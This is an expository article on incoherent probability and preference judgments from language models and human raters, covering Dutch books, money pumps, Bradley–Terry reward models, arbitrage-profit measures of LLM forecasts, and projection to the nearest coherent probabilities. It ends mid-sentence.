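# Repairing incoherent probability and preference judgments from language models and human raters

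## What coherent probabilities and transitive preferences require

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution matches all of them. A set of preferences is transitive if, whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, A is also preferred to C. People and large language models often violate both rules. These failures matter because companies now use such models to forecast events and grade the work of other models, and train new models on the preferences of human raters. Statisticians and philosophers have studied judgments of this kind since the 1920s, and have developed ways to measure the violations and to turn the judgments into coherent probabilities or a single ranking. It is harder to establish whether these repairs also make the judgments more accurate.

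*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster puts the chance that a candidate wins an election by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and the chance that the same candidate wins by at least 5% at 0.50. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second chance cannot be larger. At least one of the numbers is wrong, but we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Suppose a campaign manager will book a large hall only if the chance of winning by at least 1% is above 0.45. The manager would not book the hall based on the first forecast, but would book it based on the second, which implies that this chance is at least 0.50. According to Yuan and colleagues, forecasting systems built on language models routinely make this mistake because they answer each question separately and have no mechanism for comparing the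 answers.

In the second case, a rater compares three answers to the same question, two at a time, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each verdict may look reasonable by itself, but someone who has to publish one of the answers has no best choice, because the rater prefers another answer to each of them. A knockout contest doesn't solve this, because the answer that enters last always wins. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C; if B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

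### Events and the rules of probability

An elementary outcome is one way things could turn out, described in enough detail to answer every question on the list. An event is a set of elementary outcomes. The election example needs only three outcomes: the candidate fails to win by at least 1%, wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, or wins by 5% or more. The event "wins by at least 1%" contains the last two outcomes.

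Under the usual axioms of probability, every probability lies between 0 and 1, an event that is certain to happen has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

- Complement: an event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1.
- Partition: if exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities add up to 1.
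- Nesting: if one event implies another, the implied event is at least as probable.

The nesting rule comes from splitting the larger event in two. "Wins by at least 1%" consists of "wins by at least 5%" and "wins by at least 1% but less than 5%", which can't both happen, so its probability is the sum of theirs. If x is the probability of the second event, the forecaster's numbers give 0.40 = 0.50 + x, so x would have to be −0.10, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative.

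The two forecasts can be plotted as a point, with the 1% question first. The correct answers are (0, 0) if the candidate falls short, (1, 0) after a moderate win, and (1, 1) after a large win. These points are the corners of a triangle. Every coherent pair of forecasts lies in the triangle because it is an average of the corners, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. The forecasts (0.40, 0.50) lie outside, so they are incoherent. For any finite list of questions, the coherent answers form a convex polytope, called the coherent set below, whose corners are the correct answers under each possible outcome.

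Coherence is therefore a property of several answers taken together. A lone forecast of 0.50 for an uncertain election is always coherent.

### Dutch books

The traditional argument for coherence uses bets. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.40 should regard 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the event happens, and should be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. A Dutch book is a collection of bets at a person's own stated probabilities that loses that person money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* supplement, someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. That person will pay 51 cents for a ticket on each. The two tickets together cost 1.02 dollars and pay exactly 1 dollar, so the person is certain to lose 2 cents.

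The election forecaster does worse, losing at least 10 cents whatever the result. An opponent buys the "at least 1%" ticket from the forecaster for 40 cents and sells the forecaster the "at least 5%" ticket for 50 cents. If the candidate wins by at least 5%, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If the candidate doesn't win by at least 1%, neither ticket pays. If the winning margin is in between, the forecaster owes another dollar. The 10-cent loss is the size of the negative probability from the nesting rule multiplied by the $1 ticket payout.

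Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who gave "coherent" its technical meaning, proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits them all (as stated in *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews 2026). To make a Dutch book, an opponent needs to know only how the events are related, not what will happen.

Philosophers have raised several objections to the Dutch book argument. A person can refuse to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its main entry on the subject, and most people never meet a clever bookmaker. A friendly bookmaker could also take the other side of each bet and give the incoherent person a sure gain. Another objection is that coherence requires a probability of 1 for a logical truth and 0 for a contradiction, yet 0.5 seems more sensible for someone who has no idea which of the two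 a difficult statement is. These objections count against the claim that incoherence is always irrational, but they are much less of a problem for using the Dutch book to measure incoherence, as Andrews does. The largest profit per unit staked that a Dutch book can guarantee, here called the arbitrage profit, is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, and a linear program computes it.

Incoherent probabilities can cause practical harm even when nobody bets on them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes software that acts on a model's probabilities, for instance by flagging a claim when a probability crosses a threshold. Suppose the model answers yes with probability 0.7 when asked whether the evidence supports a claim, and yes with probability 0.6 when asked whether the evidence fails to support it. Whether the claim gets through then depends on the wording of the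 question, because a program that asks the first question and flags anything below 0.5 lets it through, while a program that asks the second and flags anything above 0.5 stops it.

### Preferences, cycles and the money pump

Here, a preference is a judgment that one item is better than another. A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Every cycle violates transitivity, but transitivity can also fail without a cycle. For example, someone may prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C.

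The counterpart of the Dutch book is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a new professor and a corrupt dean. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500, and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the title is grander and the pay only slightly lower, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean 20 dollars each time to swap to C, then to B, then back to A. The professor has then paid 60 dollars to end up with the original contract, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

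A professor who foresees the whole scheme can avoid the loss. After accepting B, the professor would also want the last swap, back to A, and would end up with A and less money. The professor therefore takes C and stops. Gustafsson replies by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a payment to leave the professor with A for good. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B, and if the professor refuses that too, C. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a small payment, so the professor pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

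Whether this makes cyclic preferences irrational is still disputed. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have attacked both the step from cycles to exploitation and the step from exploitation to irrationality. He adds that the classic argument covers only strict cycles, not cases with indifference like the one above. The professor's story also suggests that cycles may carry information. Nobody in it made a mistake, but there are two criteria, title and pay, and a different one decides the comparison between A and C.

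### From pairwise comparisons to scores

Most systems that learn from preferences assume cycles away by giving each item a single score. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 without knowing that Ernst Zermelo had used it for chess in 1928. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace its history and the many assumptions that lead to it. Each item has a positive strength s, and

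P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If an item's score r is the logarithm of its strength, the same formula becomes P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five. The odds of A beating C are 4 to 1, the product of the 2 to 1 odds for A over B and for B over C. These rates also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. The model can never make A the favourite over B, B over C and C over A at once.

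Single votes drawn from this model can still form a cycle by chance. With these strengths, one vote on each pair gives A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The opposite cycle has the same probability, which Hamilton and colleagues show is true of every triple under the model, so the chance of getting either cycle is about 18%. A few cycles in noisy data are therefore no evidence against a single scale. When the votes contain a genuine cycle, the model cannot represent it. Given one vote each for A over B, B over C, and C over A, it assigns all three items the same score and predicts even odds for every pair. It would do the same for the opposite cycle, since its scores depend only on how many comparisons each item wins.

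Modern AI training relies heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs the score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen by a rater and one rejected. For each pair, the training procedure computes the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice and penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

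Public rankings of AI systems use the same mathematics. LMArena, since renamed Arena, collects votes on pairs of model outputs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them to produce its leaderboards. According to its April 2026 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the ranking code and part of the data are public, so outsiders can audit the result. Instead of collecting human votes, developers often ask a language model, called an LLM judge, to compare or grade the outputs of other models.

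### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. When the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his scoring rule for weather forecasts (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*), his example had ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. Suppose a forecaster had given 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain on all ten. Each pair adds up to 1, and no bookmaker could construct a Dutch book against the forecaster, but the forecasts are very poor because it rained only three times.

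The Brier score measures how bad the forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. The imaginary forecaster scores 0.57. Saying 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21. Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these figures. The real forecasts in his example scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on this one. Brier wanted a score that gives forecasters no reason to misstate what they think. This score achieves that because, if the event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

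Calibration is a different virtue. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.7. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows where calibration enters the Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happens when forecasters state it. Despite the name, lower values are better, and calibrated forecasts have a value of zero. Resolution measures how far those frequencies spread around the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on the overall rate. If the event happens 30% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so their Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who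 always says 0.9 is off by 0.6, which adds 0.36 to that score.

No term in that formula compares the answers to different questions about the same day, so calibrated forecasts can be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 for rain on ten days, and it rains on seven of them, then says 0.3 on ten other days, and it rains on three. Asked separately about "no rain", the same forecaster says 0.5 on all twenty days, and ten stay dry. Every forecast matches the observed frequency, but the two answers add up to 1.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the other half, instead of 1. In this case the forecaster also failed to use what they knew about rain when answering the second question. The "no rain" forecasts score 0.25, and subtracting the rain forecasts from 1 would have scored a better 0.21.

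Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions in real systems too. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) recalculated two models' label probabilities by marginalization, the rule for summing joint probabilities. For one model, Laya, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on one dataset and improved the Brier score, but calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the rate of correct answers, rose from 0.046 to 0.124. For the other, Jev, the Brier score got worse on all three datasets tested, so following the probability axioms does not guarantee better answers.

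### Responses to incoherent judgments

One can repair incoherent judgments, model the incoherence, or use it as evidence of error.

Repair means replacing the judgments with others that satisfy the rules. For probabilities, the usual method is projection, also called coherentization, which replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent ones under a chosen distance measure. For preferences, it means finding one ranking or one set of scores that fits the comparisons as well as possible. In both cases, someone has to decide which judgments to change. The election forecasts can be reconciled by raising the first, lowering the second, or doing some of both, and the probability axioms don't determine which to choose.

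Modelling the incoherence makes most sense for preferences. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the theory behind a single reward number rests on axioms, including transitivity, that human preferences largely fail to satisfy, because they shift with time and framing and combine many qualities into one judgment. A pairwise preference model instead takes two responses and returns the probability that a rater prefers the first. It can therefore represent the professor's cycle unchanged, but it may not identify a best response.

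Incoherence can also reveal a forecaster's errors before the outcomes are known. In a consistency check, the tester asks related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. The probabilities 0.40 and 0.50 fail such a check months before the election. Passing is much weaker evidence about the forecaster's skill, since the forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day would also pass. A preference cycle proves a mistake only if the items lie on a single scale of quality, which is often in doubt for poems, advice or job offers.

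## How incoherent stated probabilities are, in people and in language models

The election forecaster is certain to lose at least 10 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 5 cents per dollar staked. Comparing that loss with the loss on another list of questions requires a method that finds the best bets against any list of stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) present such a method in *Dutch Books for Language Models* and apply it to 15 language models.

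### The arbitrage-profit program

The method starts with a matrix M that has a row for each event and a column for each elementary outcome. An entry is 1 if the event happens under that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. For the election forecasts, with the stated probabilities added on the right, the matrix is:

| Event | Falls short of 1% | Wins by 1% to 5% | Wins by 5% or more | Stated probability |
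|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 1% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Wins by at least 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, meaning the face value of the tickets bought. A negative stake means that the bettor sells tickets. Under outcome j, the bettor gains Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in total. The bettor wants the smallest of these gains to be as large as possible. Since doubling every stake would double a sure profit, the stakes need a limit, and Andrews and Sarkar let their absolute values add up to at most 1:

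arbitrage profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

As a linear program, this maximizes the guaranteed gain t, subject to the gain being at least t under every outcome. Splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold removes the absolute values. In the election example, the bettor does best by buying 0.5 of the "at least 1%" ticket and selling 0.5 of the other. The bettor then gains 0.55 if the margin falls between 1% and 5%, and 0.05 otherwise, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05.

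That figure always equals the distance from the stated answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change in any single answer. For example, the coherent pair nearest to (0.40, 0.50) is (0.45, 0.45), which is 0.05 away.

Take any coherent answers q. Some probability distribution over the outcomes produces them, and the bettor's expected gain under that distribution is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). The distribution that is worst for the bettor puts all its weight on a single outcome, so the guaranteed gain is the smallest value of this sum over the coherent set. The arbitrage profit is therefore a maximum over bets of a minimum over coherent answers. The sum is linear in the bets and linear in the answers, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets, so the minimax theorem lets us swap the order and choose q first. Once q is fixed, the best bet puts the whole stake on the event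 with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, and it earns exactly that gap. Hence

arbitrage profit = min over coherent q of maxᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives essentially the same short proof and credits the result to Schervish and colleagues and to De Bona and Finger. Repair algorithms usually minimize squared distance instead, which can lead to a different coherent point.

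Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the program with an especially incoherent set of answers about a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability of the wide range. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps 0.01113. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would close the gap.

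The profit in this case is a third of the gap because the broken rule involves three events. For an event and its complement, the profit is half the gap. An arbitrage profit of 0.002 therefore corresponds to a complement pair whose probabilities add up to 0.4 percentage points more or less than 100%, and a profit of 0.2 corresponds to a pair that is off by 40 points.

Adding questions to a list can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so a fair comparison between forecasters must use the same list. Checking a long list can also take a lot of computation. Four return ranges on each of four days give 256 outcomes. Dragonevskiy notes that for arbitrary logical combinations of statements, deciding whether the probabilities are coherent is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Checking only small groups of statements is much easier but can miss incoherence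 that appears only in the full list.

### Stock-return forecasts from 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns because the logical relations between return ranges are known in advance. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and picked two stocks for each, which gave 100 stock-days. They gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. The model gave a probability for each event to four decimal places. They asked each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked, so the model had no access to its other answers.

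The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model released shortly before the sample period, for most of their experiments. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.002067, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of the profit.

This was the most coherent of the 15 models. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times as high. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Arbitrage profit distinguished the models better than the Brier score did. The confidence interval for the difference between two models excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs with arbitrage profit, compared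 with 32 with the Brier score.

A correlation between coherence and accuracy across models can't establish that repairing a model's answers would make them more accurate. A stronger model may be more coherent and more accurate for the same underlying reason. The accuracy scores are also less reliable because some of the other models have training data from after the sample period, which may include the returns. Paleka and colleagues had earlier found a similar correlation with a different set of checks, so the pattern is probably not limited to stock returns.

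The method works equally well when no outcome exists yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about the return on a single trading day two, five and ten years after the original date, and found mean profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, respectively.

### Joint events, stray remarks and repeated questions

Incoherence grew when the questions linked two stocks. With 14 questions about each stock and 16 about both together, such as whether one would fall sharply while the other rose sharply, the mean profit was 0.0024 higher than without the joint questions. Part of that increase could come from the longer list, so the researchers also compared lists of eight questions, each with four single-stock events and four joint events. In the "linked" lists, the joint events together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the "dispersed"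 lists, they were spread over different single-stock events. The profit was 0.00097 higher with the linked lists, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021. But a linked list contains one more equation that the answers can violate, so the comparison doesn't show that linked questions make the individual answers worse.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a remark that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence significantly, some about tenfold. The biggest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

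All 14 questions came with the same note, so a forecaster who took it into account consistently would still give coherent answers, even if optimism carries some information about a stock. One plausible explanation for the incoherence is that mentioning 70% pulls every answer towards 70%, including the answers for events that can't all be that likely.

The model's answers were more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. They were much less coherent when the prompt told the model to count those frequencies itself and start from them, or when it included a news headline about the company.

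Random variation explains little of this incoherence. Averaging the answers to each question over five passes before computing the profit reduced it only modestly. This averaging can't raise the profit above the average of the separate profits, because distance to a convex set is a convex function. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time, so there was little noise to remove.

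Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing events that were less closely related logically increased it. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently give coherent answers when all the questions are in one prompt. Those answers are not necessarily more accurate, since a model could derive all 14 from one poor estimate for the four ranges.

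### Human judgments and the sampling explanation

Psychologists documented incoherent probabilities in people long before anyone tested language models. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave participants a description of a woman named Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. Participants judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, breaks the nesting rule.

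Later researchers looked for regularities across many events instead of individual fallacies. They asked about two events and combinations of them, then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, brought this approach to language models. Two of their identities are:

Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

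Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

In people's answers, Z₁ averages roughly zero, but the average of Z₃ is positive. The deviation depends on the balance of plus and minus terms in the identity. One extra plus term gives a positive value, and two give about twice as much. Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two LLaMA-2 models on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. All four models were incoherent in the same pattern as people, though the larger model in each family deviated less.

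A theory called the Bayesian Sampler explains the pattern in people. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ for each event but can reach it only by imagining N cases and counting how often the event happens. The person then combines the count with a prior expectation, centred on 0.5, whose strength is β. On average, the stated probability is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 10 and β = 1, answers move towards 0.5, so an event with an underlying probability of 0.9 gets 0.83 and one with 0.1 gets 0.17. In Z₃ the underlying probabilities cancel, but each term also contributes β/(N + 2β), or 1/12, so two plus terms and one minus term leave a surplus of 1/12, about 0.08. In Z₁ the surpluses cancel too. They also don't show up in a complement check, since 0.83 and 0.17 still add up to 1. If this theory is right, a tester who checks only complements will see no average deviation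 in someone whose other answers are systematically incoherent.

The theory also fits how answers vary when the experimenter repeats a question. Answers vary most when their average is near 0.5 and least when it is near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against the mean is shaped like an upside-down U. Counting a limited number of imagined cases produces this shape, because the variance of the stated probability is Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)². Zhu and Griffiths found the same shape in the language models.

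These results don't prove that language models imagine cases and count them. A rival theory, in which random errors corrupt the counts, predicts similar deviations, and the language-model results don't distinguish it from the Bayesian Sampler. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can be written as Bayesian inference about a hidden process that generates the text. The derivation assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for words.

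### Newer models

Models remained incoherent after GPT-4. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested seven models on uncertain claims, their negations, and more specific and more general versions. When they asked GPT-4o directly, its probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59 of 100 pairs. It gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the more general one only 66% of the time. The 66% somewhat understates GPT-4o's coherence, because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures, although the nesting rule allows them.

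*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5 directly with people. The human answers came from Americans whom Huang and colleagues had surveyed shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning particular states and combinations of states. The researchers asked GPT-5 the same questions in 553 runs, each time giving it the age, sex, education and home state of one participant.

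| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap between 1 and the sum for an event and its complement | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap between 1 and the sum for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |

GPT-5 also almost never made the more extreme mistake of rating "A and B" above both A and B, which accounted for 37% of people's conjunction fallacies.

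The complement figures overstate GPT-5's coherence, however. Imannezhad and colleagues let it see its seven most recent questions and answers, as a rough imitation of human working memory. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 could always see its answer for Biden before giving the one for Trump. The human participants also answered these questions in one block, which makes their average gap of almost 25 percentage points more surprising. But the comparison doesn't show how coherent GPT-5 would have been if it had answered the questions in separate sessions.

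In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) did use separate sessions, and tested newer models on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. This law requires a probability stated directly to match the one calculated from its parts. In one of his examples, several sources, some more careful than others, report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. The chance that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. Combining these gives the same answer, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

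OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the rule, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct and the rebuilt answer. Other models did worse. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26 on Potash's main scale, which uses log-odds. He then asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over wordings would remove much of its incoherence, but Gemini's persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove them.

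The persistent gaps also varied from question to question, and the small average lean was positive in some models and negative in others. This makes a single formula that stretches answers away from 0.5 an unattractive repair for these models. Such a formula would restore coherence if every answer were merely too close to 0.5, as in the Bayesian Sampler. Potash concludes that no fixed correction will work.

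Potash's questions have exact correct answers, so he could also measure how incoherence relates to error. Within every model, larger gaps accompanied larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly because two different answers for the same quantity can't both be right. But we can't tell from a gap which answer to keep. The rebuilt answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Potash also compared different wordings of the same question, and those that drew out more reasoning had neither smaller nor larger gaps.

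### Broad and narrow categories

The same rule applies to software that sorts text into categories. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* tested two such models, Jev and Laya. Each returns a probability for every option it is offered, and the probabilities for any one question add up to 1, but they can conflict with the model's answers to another question. For each of 2,500 texts, the study compared the probability of a broad category with the total probability of the narrower labels inside it. It measured the conflict by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 (complete agreement) to 1. Jev's average total variation was between 0.219 and 0.349 on the three datasets, while Laya's was higher, between 0.424 and 0.689.

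Rebuilding the label probabilities in two stages, first the broad category and then the label within it, had opposite effects on the two models. On a dataset of user requests with 150 possible labels, it reduced Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%.

A request for help paying an electricity bill shows how Jev lost accuracy. Asked to choose directly among all the labels, Jev gave the correct one, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. Asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility", which is a reasonable reading of the request, but the dataset files bill payments under "banking". Jev gave "banking" a probability of zero, so the rebuilt probability of "pay bill" was also zero, and the top label became "calculator". Laya had more to gain because its direct answers were so unreliable that shuffling the list of labels changed its choice more than 60% of the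 time. The study can't establish exactly why the two-stage version was better for Laya, since the wording, the number of options and their order all changed at once.

### Must next-word predictors be incoherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are inherently incoherent and that training cannot fix this. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then outputs the most likely word or draws one at random. When asked how likely an event is, it therefore produces the figure most likely to follow the question, which is not the same as its best estimate of the probability.

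In Goldstein's example, A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about their probabilities:

| Confidence in the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. The likeliest answer is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B" it is 30%, because two hypotheses give that answer and their probabilities total 0.6. A model that always outputs the likeliest answer will give 30%, 40% and 30%. Someone trading 100-dollar tickets at those prices would buy A for 30 dollars and B for 40, sell "A or B" for 30, and lose 40 dollars whatever happened. The other side would make an arbitrage profit of 0.133 per unit staked. A person with the same uncertainty could average the hypotheses and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent. A similar argument, with rankings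 of three options in place of the hypotheses, applies to preference cycles.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, is that the model's answers to different questions all derive from a single view of what might be true. The second is that the model is uncertain, meaning it assigns less than half its confidence to any one hypothesis. Goldstein expects this uncertainty to last because training penalizes extreme predictions.

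Andrews and Sarkar's success with 14 questions in one prompt doesn't refute Goldstein's argument, which explicitly allows for it. Once the model has written that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a good next-word predictor can predict with certainty that the next figure should be 70%. The argument applies only when the questions are asked in separate sessions. This substantially restricts the claim in Goldstein's title, since it means that next-word prediction as such doesn't prevent coherent answers.

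GPT-OSS-120B gave the same figure in all five repeated passes for 95% of the questions, which is a bigger problem for Goldstein's explanation. For most of those questions, the model must put nearly all its confidence in one answer. If it were semantically coherent, those answers would nearly always come from the same hypothesis and fit together. They don't, so most of this model's incoherence probably comes from a failure of semantic coherence rather than the mechanism Goldstein describes. The argument doesn't show that this failure is permanent. Potash also found that models came very close to coherence in separate sessions when a prompt stated all the numbers for a simple calculation.

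Dragonevskiy offers an explanation that fits the stray remarks better. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, and they write in different styles. A perfect next-word predictor will use the style of a question as a clue to which author would answer it. If the style identifies the right author 60% of the time, the model will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when a question resembles the first author's writing and 0.4 when it resembles the second's. It is coherent within each style, but someone who buys a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sells it back at 0.6 makes a sure profit. More data won't help, because the model is already predicting the text correctly, even though a user's style is not evidence of whether the claim is true.

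On this account, training has to compare answers across contexts. Dragonevskiy tried this by training a small model against an adversary that searched for profitable bets. The model's incoherence on negated claims fell by a factor of about a hundred, but in half the runs it ended up giving coherent, uninformative answers. The problem went away after he added a term that rewarded calibration.

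## Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones

Projection replaces a list of stated probabilities with the coherent list that differs from it least. Unlike Dragonevskiy's training method, it corrects the model's answers without changing the model. It needs only the answers and the logical relations between the events, so it works before anyone knows the outcomes.

### The optimization problem

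Let p be the list of stated probabilities. Under squared distance, projection solves

minimize Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² over all coherent lists q.

The matrix M from the arbitrage-profit program turns this into something a computer can solve. Every coherent list comes from some set of outcome probabilities πⱼ, so the computer can search over those instead:

minimize Σᵢ (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ)², where every πⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ πⱼ = 1.

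This is a quadratic program, and standard software solves it quickly unless there are too many outcomes. For the election forecasts (0.40, 0.50), the solution assigns a probability of 0.55 to falling short of 1%, zero to a moderate win and 0.45 to a large win, so the repaired forecasts are (0.45, 0.45). The forecasts meet in the middle because moving both by 0.05 gives a squared distance of 0.005, while moving only one by 0.10 gives 0.01.

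The same method works for complements. If the model said yes with probability 0.7 when asked whether the evidence supports a claim, and 0.6 when asked whether it fails to, the repaired probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45. If exactly one of three events must happen, forecasts of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 exceed the required total of 1 by 0.3, so subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

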